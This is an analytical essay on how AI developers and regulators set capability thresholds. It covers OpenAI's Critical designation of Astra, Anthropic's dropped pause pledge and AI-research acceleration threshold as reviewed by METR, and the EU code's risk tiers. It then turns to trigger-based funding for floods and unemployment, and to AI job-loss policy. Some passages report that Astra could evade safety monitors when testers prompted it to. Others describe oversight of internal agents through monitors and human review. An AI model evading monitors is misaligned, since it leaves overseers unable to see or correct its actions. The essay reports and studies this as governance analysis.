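The decision rested partly on a rule made in advance. Under the framework, a model with High or Critical capability needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour as well as against malicious users. The framework sets no pass mark for good behaviour, but it leaves staff to choose a measure and a required level for each safeguard. By September OpenAI also had alignment tests that could block a model from internal use, so GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed a test with a fixed mark. On the public evidence, though, a threshold set in advance required OpenAI to be satisfied with the model's behaviour, and OpenAI used its judgement to decide that it wasn't.

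### Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds

Anthropic similarly divides the danger from chemical and biological weapons into two levels. CB-1 covers known weapons, and a model reaches that threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use one. CB-2 covers novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In May 2025, before it used these names, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the equivalent of CB-1 in its policy at the time.

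In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, CB-2. Both statements can be true, since a model might help an expert team a great deal without bringing a weapon of the novelty and severity covered by CB-2 within reach. However, outsiders can't tell from words such as "significantly" how much more help would have changed the verdict.

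OpenAI has a comparable Critical threshold for novel biological threats and has tried to quantify it. The Astra system card lists four prediction tasks based on unpublished or proprietary laboratory data. One task is to predict which variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly. The mark is 0.600, and Astra scored 0.528, almost the same as Sol. Another is to predict which animal cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter. The mark is 0.75, and Astra's best score was 0.45. Readers can use these numbers to see how close a model came to each mark and whether scores are changing between models. OpenAI concedes that the marks are hard to set, and it surveyed 14 outside experts on three of the four. Even a model that passed every task would have shown only that it could predict experimental results, which OpenAI treats as a proxy for the ability to design something dangerous.

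### The dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic has also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and now would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its rivals. In place of the promise, it publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

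Its main reason was that if one careful company paused, developers with weaker protections would set the pace of development, which could make the world less safe. It also argued that many evaluation results were ambiguous, so it often couldn't show convincingly whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, and that no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone.

Critics reply that a promise to pause is most useful when competition makes it hard to pause, and that the new policy lets Anthropic continue in that situation. Chris Painter of METR also worried, in comments to TIME, that without sharp thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. The new reports may describe the danger more fully than a yes-or-no verdict would, but they don't commit the company to a particular response.

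Anthropic's argument about rivals has some merit, but it supports a narrower exception than the one Anthropic made. OpenAI's framework has had such an exception since April 2025. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's conduct in August also suggests that a leading company can pause some training for a few weeks despite close competition. It is weaker evidence that a company could keep the old pledge, which might have required a pause of many months.

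### Risk tiers in the EU code

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes a similar scheme part of complying with the AI Act. Developers who sign it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, define risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify. They must use tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though developers may also consider risk estimates or a model's tendencies. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.

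Signatories must describe the safeguards that each tier would require. They must also estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and forecasts made jointly with other developers. They must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They may go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable, after allowing a safety margin for errors in their tests and safeguards.

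The estimate the code requires is its most useful addition, because it turns a forecast into a deadline for preparing safeguards. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the code and California's law. The framework's risk categories include cyber offence. Astra was declared Critical about three months later. An estimate that gave serious weight to a date that early would have been a strong reason to write the Critical standards in the spring. However, the code does not penalise developers for poor forecasts, and a company that expects to reach the next tier in several years has less to prepare.

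### Caution on the developer's terms

A precautionary designation protects people while evidence is still coming in, but it makes the label less informative. If OpenAI treats every strong new model as possibly High, the label no longer helps a regulator tell those models apart. A developer could preserve that information by publishing both the capability level for which it is applying safeguards and its estimate of the probability that the model has reached that level. OpenAI applied High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex but did not state that probability.

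OpenAI's decision to classify Astra as Critical shows that a company assessing itself will sometimes reach an inconvenient conclusion. But this was in some respects an easy test, because the label also advertises a powerful product, and OpenAI already had safeguards ready and could release the model within two days. Anthropic's promise to pause would have been a harder test, but Anthropic withdrew it. The EU code provides a partial outside check by normally requiring independent evaluators, but the developer still defines the tiers and decides which risks are acceptable.

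On 30 November, OpenAI proposed common rules under which leading developers would demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI Is Ready to Give Up Superintelligence If Humanity Cannot Control It* (2026). For the first threshold, they would have to show that people can monitor a model's behaviour well enough. That could have been difficult to show for GPT-6 Astra. On the day it released Astra, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

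## Can a threshold be declared crossed on a forecast?

The thresholds in those release decisions apply to models that already exist. Anthropic also has a threshold for the pace of its own research, and on 10 November 2026 it announced that this threshold had been crossed. It based that decision on its overall progress and the models it expected to build, because the evidence from its current models was inconclusive.

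Such a threshold is useful because if AI speeds up AI research, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. If AI cut the doubling time of the time horizon from four months to two, the regulator in the earlier example, which needed 12 months to respond, would have to start when the time horizon reached 2.5 hours instead of 20.

### What the policy requires

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways of reaching the threshold under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. One is a single model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic wrote in its 9 November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not seem close to being able to do this.

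The November announcement relied on the other way, which concerns the pace of progress across models. Anthropic must "observe or expect" that pace to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would at baseline. It compares the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automated research or engineering, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. It must also seem likely that continuing the trend would accelerate progress even more.

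The wording leaves Anthropic a lot of room because it doesn't define how probable a doubling must be before the company "expects" it, or what share of the doubling is "substantial". The size of the speed-up also depends on the baseline. If AI accounted for 80 percent of a doubling, as METR roughly estimated in its study of 5 November, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. Measured against that pace, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2), which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues used in their November forecast.

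On a strict reading, the pace must be double what Anthropic would have expected without AI, and 1.7 times falls short. If AI's share stayed at 80 percent, the total pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to meet that requirement. Anthropic may not read its policy this strictly, since doing so would make the separate condition about the cause of the doubling unnecessary. But on METR's figures, whether the company had crossed the threshold depends on which reading is used.

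### Faster researchers and faster progress

Anthropic states in the policy that doubling progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. In informal Slack polls, its staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. The Indian Express reports that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little effort.

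Even if the answers were accurate, progress would speed up much less than 12-fold. Suppose that a share s of the time needed to improve a model goes on work that AI makes k times faster, and the rest goes on waiting for training runs. The overall speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If s is one half, progress is 1.71 times as fast when k is 6 and 1.85 times as fast when k is 12. Doubling everyone's productivity from 6 to 12 therefore raises the pace of progress by only 8 percent. In this simple case, even infinitely fast staff could at most double the original pace.

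Real research is less rigid, because people who finish sooner can try more ideas. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts one researcher telling METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more of them. However, extra experiments compete for the same computers, and many produce nothing useful.

Counting code has the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer was contributing eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and said this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that the figure still implied that a researcher's total output had more than doubled. His calculation assumes that each line is as useful and concise as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. If he is right,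 Anthropic's researchers had doubled their output by June, but that alone would not have met the threshold.

### From February to November

Anthropic first made a public case about this risk in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but did not think the report adequately supported it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

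METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating any of it. METR accepted the low risk estimate because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated an important field. It recommended that Anthropic publish more leading indicators. Anthropic already had some, since the unpublished material it shared included results of internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

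In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but believed that AI had since become a key reason the faster pace continued. The private version, which METR read, was less reassuring. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

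METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. That is below 2, but nobody can measure the pace of research to within 1.5 percent. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

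Anthropic also revised its prospectus over the same weeks. In the original version, filed on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that it had already failed to notice one until afterwards, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

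A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the Mythos 5.2 system card that it did not think the model had met the threshold, although it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because the system card is about a particular model and the later statement is about where the company's research is heading. But someone who read only the system card would have misunderstood Anthropic's position.

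### How METR arrived at 1.9

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch capabilities index to score the company's models, both released and unreleased, and measured how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. Globaia, which publishes charts of AI trends, gives the two slopes as about 15 and 29 points a year:

acceleration = 29 / 15 ≈ 1.9

METR dated unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees could use them. The Indian Express describes three, whose training runs finished in July, August to September, and September to October. Anthropic's own estimate, in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. METR explained that its figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. A few high scores at the end of a trend that covers only a year can make it much steeper.

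| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main benchmark estimate | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's estimate in the Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR's estimates with other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

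Treating the 95 percent interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40 percent chance that the pace had at least doubled. But Brinsa points out that the interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not about which models to include or how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about difficulty, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

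Difficulty matters this much because the index has no natural unit, so nobody knows whether ten points at the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten points lower down. If each point gained since October 2025 represented only three-quarters as much progress as an earlier one, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.45, though the ranking of the models would stay the same.

The lower figure for all developers, 1.4, is also open to interpretation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) includes it among the study's important limitations. If Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025, some of its later growth was catching up, and 1.4 would be closer to the truth. But if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, their old scores would be inflated, making 1.4 too low.

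Mowshowitz adds that, from the public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate. The unreleased models make that explanation harder to defend. More models would help settle the question, as would the method in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, which fits several curves and compares how well each predicts results that were not used to fit it. A straight line with one jump and a line that bends upwards would give different forecasts for Anthropic's next few models.

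### What caused the acceleration

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Compute was already growing before October 2025, so only a change in its growth rate could explain a change in the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year. Suppose compute accounted for half of the 15 points Anthropic used to gain each year. For compute alone to raise the annual gain to 29 points, its contribution would have to rise from 7.5 points to 21.5. If capability follows the logarithm of compute, training compute would have to grow about a hundredfold a year. METR examined Anthropic's figures for training compute and is very unlikely to have missed a change that large.

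Ruling out compute as the cause of the acceleration doesn't show that AI was responsible, because Anthropic may also have hired more people or had better ideas. METR looked at headcount, surveys, about 15 interviews, and which staff had contributed to which advances. One researcher interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists people and can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. METR's 80 percent is a subjective estimate for October 2026.

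The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. The steeper trend begins in October 2025, but METR thinks other causes probably played a large role late that year. If the slope stayed the same afterwards while AI's contribution grew, the other causes must have faded at about the same rate. That could have happened if, for example, the benefits of a good idea ran out just as the company's models became useful research assistants. The pace may also have kept increasing, with too few models to show it.

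The cause matters for the policy's last condition, that continuing the trend is likely to bring more acceleration. A feedback loop, in which each model helps build a better one, could do that, but a burst of hiring alone would not. Writers for the publication Scheme, whom Globaia cites, argue that a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a loop does. They suggest the jump may have come from one larger training run, in which case the real speed-up might be only 1.2 to 1.5. METR's compute data make that cause less likely but don't rule out other one-time causes.

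METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this finding, having changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study. If the current pace continues, 2027 will bring roughly two years of progress at the old rate. With a feedback loop, Lifland and colleagues' forecasting model gives four to five years, and a small chance of much more.

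### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic had the right to remove from METR's report any information that was not already public, and METR was entitled to say whether anything had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from the report, which was about 100 pages long, and described the purpose as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

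The public can read METR's conclusions and the benchmark trend. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

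Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason to withhold research methods but a weaker one to withhold overall forecasts, because a competitor would learn little about how to train a model from a prediction of its benchmark score.

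METR took no payment for the study apart from free use of Anthropic's models, but it depends on companies for this kind of access. It noted that criticising the redactions could make future access harder. One member of its team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Disclosing this was helpful, but readers who cannot see the evidence must rely largely on the evaluators' independence.

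### Why wait for the results, or why not

Anthropic has a good reason to let expectations count, because much of its evidence is, as it wrote in the prospectus, "derived from lagging indicators". A benchmark trend shows faster progress only after researchers have built the better models. If progress doubled from 15 to 30 points a year, models would be only about 4 points above the old trend after three months and 7.5 points above it after six. Globaia notes that scores on the public version of the index can shift by a few points whenever Epoch AI recalculates it. Anthropic might therefore need six months of results to be reasonably sure that the rate had doubled, and by then it would have made a year's progress at the old rate.

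Outsiders wait even longer, because companies use models internally before releasing them and may never release some. When Epoch AI updated its public dashboard on 5 November, it put the frontier's average growth since reasoning models appeared at 14 points a year. That average would not have shown a doubling at Anthropic.

However, forecasts give early warning only if they are accurate, and few people expected this acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. If Anthropic had relied on such forecasts in early 2026, they would have triggered the threshold no sooner than the benchmark results did.

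It is also much harder to check whether a company was right to expect something than whether it happened. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Without these details, it would be hard to show later that the determination was wrong. If progress slowed in 2027, Anthropic could say its forecast had been reasonable at the time.

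The larger risk is that a company will not disclose what it expects. Anthropic's announcement was cautious, since the company could have waited for stronger evidence. But a less cautious company could delay under the same rule by keeping its private forecast of the acceleration at 1.9 until its results clearly exceeded 2. Outsiders could not question that forecast because they would not know it existed.

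The company could let others check its expectation without revealing how it trains its models. It could give an evaluator dated predictions for its next models' scores, with probabilities, and let the evaluator publish them a year later. At 29 points a year, the best score should rise by about 14.5 points in six months, compared with about 7.5 if progress returned to the old rate. METR has already seen Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, so it could at least report how accurately they matched the results.

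Anthropic had a reason to be candid in its prospectus that its safety policy does not provide, because investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk. The announcement may also have appealed to some investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on Mowshowitz's blog, describes AI that improves itself, or "closing the loop", as the company's core business plan. It is easier for a company to declare a threshold crossed when that is also evidence of commercial success than when it would delay a product.

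### What the declaration changed

The declaration did not require Anthropic to stop or slow its research, because in February the company had dropped its pledge to pause. The policy instead sets out plans for greater oversight and security at this stage. Under one plan that Zinner describes, called "eyes on everything", Anthropic would record all critical AI development and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by both people and models. The company also plans to test systematically whether its models' goals match its own. It wants its internal tests to find more ways around a model's safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug-bounty programme combined.

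These measures address the danger, which Anthropic described to investors, that people could lose track of research as AI carries out more of it. But Anthropic calls them plans in its policy, and it made the declaration before it had finished deciding what it meant in practice. In the same filing, the company said it was still assessing the data and evaluating the implications. By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. McCandlish had promised on 5 November that a report would follow within weeks, with the company's analysis of its progress, its position under the policy and new safety measures.

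Anthropic recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but says in its policy that it cannot commit to following them alone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for developers to improve their models more slowly, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes from the prospectus that the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Anthropic's own threshold therefore cannot bring about the response that Amodei considers most important.

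According to Globaia, Lifland and colleagues argue that if an AI system that can match the best human researchers is coming in 2027, developers urgently need to pause or slow down substantially. They would prefer an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They also think China could probably steal the method for training such a system and catch up within a few months. If so, an American company that refused to pause would gain only a short lead.

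### Indicators for more than one company

A doubling of a company's own past rate of improvement would be a poor trigger for an industry-wide slowdown. A developer that went from gaining 10 index points a year to gaining 20 would cross the threshold, while one that had always gained 25 a year would not, even though it was improving faster. A shared rule would need either an absolute limit on the rate or a measure that means the same thing at every company.

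One candidate is the share of research that AI carries out. Anthropic divides the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task and rates each one every month on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full automation). Claude "leads" a task if it takes a general request and does most of the work, with a person approving the result. Globaia reports that Claude led 1 percent of the work in March 2026, 3 percent in April, 12 in May, 14 in June, 22 in July and 26 in August. No part of the work was fully automated.

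This is a better leading indicator than benchmark scores because it measures how researchers are working before their next model is ready, but it doesn't directly measure the pace of progress. AI could lead most tasks while a few human decisions or a shortage of available computers still held up the work. Extending the rise from March to August in a straight line would put the share at 100 percent around November 2027. Mowshowitz cites a similar extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which research is close to fully automated by the end of that year. But the remaining tasks are probably the hardest to hand over. In Epoch AI's map of 62 research tasks, people still choose what to work on, allocate computing power and decide which models to release, with AI only helping them think.

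The ratings also need outside checks, because Claude produces them. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude's ratings exactly matched those of staff 59 percent of the time and were within one level 97 percent of the time. Two members of staff agreed exactly on only 35 percent of tasks, so Claude's ratings are fairly consistent with human ones. But collaborating on a task and leading it are adjacent levels, so an error of one level can change the headline share. Anthropic has asked for shared definitions and outside verification, and any rule that compared companies would need both.

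Regulators could also watch how well people are supervising automated research. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. An automated monitor blocked about one action in 47,000, and people reviewed every blocked action within a week. Another monitor flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and roughly 50 of those reached a human reviewer. If the number of agents grew tenfold while the number of reviewers stayed the same, people would see a much smaller share of the work, even if the benchmark trend didn't change.

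Another measure is the share of a company's computing power that goes to safety research. Anthropic reported that safety research used 6 percent of its research computing during one week in July, counting work that contributed equally to safety and capabilities as capabilities research. METR had planned to check this split, but Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic dropped that part of the study midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

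## Which indicators can release or withhold money?

Anthropic's threshold left the company free to decide what to do after crossing it, but some funders commit in advance to pay a set sum when an indicator reaches a set level. Aid agencies do this with flood forecasts, and American states with unemployment rates. OpenAI wants governments to do it with measures of AI's effect on jobs.

### Paying before a flood

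In forecast-based finance, an aid agency and its funder agree beforehand on a forecast, a threshold and a list of actions. The Red Cross Red Crescent's *Forecast-based Financing practitioners manual* explains that the fund pays automatically when the forecast reaches the threshold. Some payments will be unnecessary, so *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, 2015) proposed a method for choosing actions that accounts for the risk of "acting in vain".

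The Bangladesh Red Crescent runs a two-stage scheme for river floods. According to its *Forecast based early action triggered in Bangladesh for Floods EAP2019BD02* (2020), the first trigger was a forecast from a global system, GloFAS, of at least a 50 percent chance of a one-in-ten-year flood lasting three days. On 24 June 2020, GloFAS forecast that the river at one station would pass that level on 2 July, and preparations began. The second trigger was a five-day forecast from Bangladesh's own flood centre. The World Meteorological Organization's *Early action to save lives in Bangladesh amid severe flood forecast* (2020) reports that by 30 June the flood centre had confirmed the danger and the Red Crescent was acting.

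The Red Crescent had planned on ten days between the first trigger and the flood but got eight, so the revised plan uses a newer version of GloFAS that forecasts 15 days ahead. IFRC's *Bangladesh* (2021), a summary of the plan from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, estimates that 60 percent of first-stage triggers would reach the second stage. This figure compares one forecast with another, so it isn't a hit rate and doesn't measure how often a flood followed a trigger or how many floods came without one.

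The two stages limit the cost of the other 40 percent, because the Red Crescent prepares in the first stage without handing out cash. IFRC (2024) put the plan's total budget at 349,920 Swiss francs, including 90,488 for stocks and yearly preparation. The fund released the remaining 259,432 francs when the trigger was met in July 2024. IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Activation Report* (2025) counts 28,948 people assisted, which works out to about nine francs per person.

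A funder still has to know roughly how often it will pay for nothing. IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025), which covers a simplified version of these plans, lists false activations among the risks to their finances. In Uganda, as Ficchì describes, researchers ran the forecasting system over 21 years of past weather and calculated how false alarms changed with lead time and trigger probability. The Uganda Red Cross used the results to choose its triggers and locations. Even that record is short for rare events, since a place will have only about two once-in-ten-year floods in that time. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-driven job losses.

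### Benefits that switch on with unemployment

Workers who lose their jobs in the United States can usually draw unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. Since 1970 a programme called Extended Benefits has added more weeks when a state's unemployment is high. It uses two measures. The total unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that is out of work and looking for a job. The insured rate is the number of people receiving regular benefits divided by the number of workers the system covers. Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026) sets out the triggers:

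| Trigger | Level | Comparison with the same 13 weeks in earlier years | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required in every state | Insured rate of 5% | At least 120% of the average for the previous two years | Up to 13 |
| Optional | Insured rate of 6% | None | Up to 13 |
| Optional | Total rate of 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate in either of the previous two years | Up to 13 |
| Part of the same option | Total rate of 8% | At least 110% of the rate in either of the previous two years | Up to 20 |

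The comparison with earlier years stops a state with permanently high unemployment from paying extended benefits indefinitely. But NELP's *Background Paper on The Federal Extended Benefits* (2015) points out that it also means unemployment has to keep rising for the benefits to continue. Suppose a state's insured rate has been 3 percent for years, jumps to 5.5 percent and stays there. In the first year it is 183 percent of the earlier average, and in the second it is 129 percent, so the required trigger stays on. In the third year it is 100 percent and the benefits stop, although job prospects have not improved. The rate would have had to reach 6.6 percent for the benefits to continue. A lasting loss of jobs to AI could produce this pattern.

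The insured rate also leaves out people who have used up their regular benefits, the people Extended Benefits exists to help. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020* (2020) shows the effect in Arkansas in December 2020. Total unemployment there was 6.6 percent, nearly twice the rate of a year earlier, but the insured rate was only 2.37 percent and extended benefits had ended in October. They would have continued under the optional trigger based on total unemployment. People's Policy Project's *States Should Activate Extended Benefit Triggers* (2021) found benefits ending the following spring in many states where millions of people still couldn't find work. When a state's trigger turns off, all extended payments stop at once, even for people partway through their extra weeks.

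States have a reason to prefer the slower trigger because they normally pay half the cost. During the pandemic, the federal government paid all of it, and 13 states adopted the total-rate trigger only while the full federal funding lasted.

None of the triggers has been on anywhere since April 2022. A U.S. Senate bill, the *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025*, would switch benefits on at a total unemployment rate of 5.5 percent, regardless of the rate in earlier years. That would make little difference at present, because only the District of Columbia, at 5.7 percent, and Puerto Rico, at 6.1 percent, averaged above that level over the three months to April, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?*

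The same page describes a more sensitive trigger in Massachusetts, which offers 30 weeks of regular benefits instead of 26 when unemployment in any of its metropolitan areas exceeds 5.1 percent. That has been the case since April 2025, although the statewide rate is 4.3 percent. AI could likewise badly hurt workers in a few occupations before it noticeably changed a state's overall unemployment rate.

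### Proposals to pay when AI displaces workers

An OpenAI policy paper from April 2026 proposes what it calls adaptive safety nets. According to the summary in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, governments would first make sure existing programmes work at scale, then define cash support, training and wage insurance that expand when "AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds". Wage insurance makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Quartz adds that the extra help would start without new legislation and wind down as the labour market recovered.

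The summary doesn't specify the measure or the level, and OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). OpenAI has since funded outside work on the missing parts. *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists 14 grants, including one for a commission of the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute that will link indicators of disruption to policy playbooks. Another funds the design of "livelihood insurance" that pays out after broad changes in an occupation. Results are due in 2027.

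Anthropic (2026) is more specific about the indicator. Its *Economic Policy Framework*, published in June, sorts policies into three tiers by the severity of disruption and uses the unemployment rate as the primary trigger, because it is reported regularly and widely understood. The first tier, at about 5 percent unemployment, includes investment accounts for every American, wage insurance and training grants. The second, at about 10 percent, adds longer unemployment benefits with an automatic trigger that is the same in every state, and payments to people who have used up their benefits or can't find a first job. Anthropic would also support rules at that level to make firms displace workers more slowly, provided the rules applied to every firm. The third tier begins when unemployment exceeds its historical peaks. Anthropic names candidates for this tier, such as a universal basic income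 and taxes on AI use, but says it isn't ready to advocate any of them.

The tiers describe scenarios better than they work as triggers. The framework doesn't specify what should happen at 7 percent unemployment, or how long the rate has to stay at a given level to trigger a response. "Historical peaks" could mean the 14.8 percent of April 2020 or the roughly 25 percent of 1933. Some first-tier policies also can't wait for a trigger. The investment accounts need years to grow, so Anthropic wants them to start before any disruption is visible.

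A harder problem is telling a temporary shock from a lasting one, because the unemployment rate can be the same in both. Anthropic wants temporary help for the first and permanent changes for the second, and warns that some policies suited to a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting one. *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) also argues for different support in each case. Output might help to distinguish them, since it normally falls in a recession but is at a record high alongside record unemployment in Anthropic's third tier. *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (Axios, 2026), which reports on scenarios that Anthropic's economists published in September, likewise describes the strongest growth as coming with the greatest disruption for office workers. A rule that released money only when the economy shrank would then release nothing in the worst case for workers.

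Some critics oppose making support conditional on AI having caused the job loss. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* compares OpenAI's help for particular industries with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct American programme for workers hurt by imports, and argues that the programme's eligibility rules were too restrictive. It calls on Congress to expand programmes for all workers instead. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* similarly argues for repairing ordinary unemployment insurance, because nobody knows which jobs AI will affect. By contrast, AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* argues that the existing system is inadequate and proposes a separate AI Displacement Insurance.

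The critics are right that eligibility shouldn't depend on proving that AI caused a job loss. If a clerk loses her job in the same month that her employer buys AI software and closes an office, she can't prove which one was responsible, and her rent is the same either way. But a government could use evidence about AI to decide when to expand a programme and then pay everyone who is out of work.

The other difficulty is timing. An automatic trigger is most useful if Congress passes it before very severe disruption, but Axios judged in *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) that many of OpenAI's proposals would become politically viable only after such disruption.

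### Adoption, displacement and need

Suppose an accounting firm starts using AI and keeps all its staff, who now go home earlier. A rival that never uses AI loses clients to the first firm and dismisses 20 people. A survey of AI use would not identify those workers. If 12 of them quickly find similar jobs, the other eight need support. A graduate whom neither firm hired may also need support, but a count of layoffs would not include her.

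The best-known official measure of AI adoption is the share of firms that tell the US Census Bureau they use it. This measure suits a trigger because it is regular, public and outside the control of AI companies. But it covers only the first step in the example. A firm that uses a chatbot to draft advertisements gives the same answer as one that has automated its customer service. The Bureau has also changed the wording of its question, which breaks the series. Measures of how intensively firms use AI would be more informative, and Anthropic recommends that governments collect them. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) reported that Claude's users were increasingly handing it whole tasks instead of working through them with it. Such delegation is probably closer to displacement than the share of firms using AI, but the data come from one company's customers.

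Evidence of displacement is strongest for young workers. The economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that US employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement.

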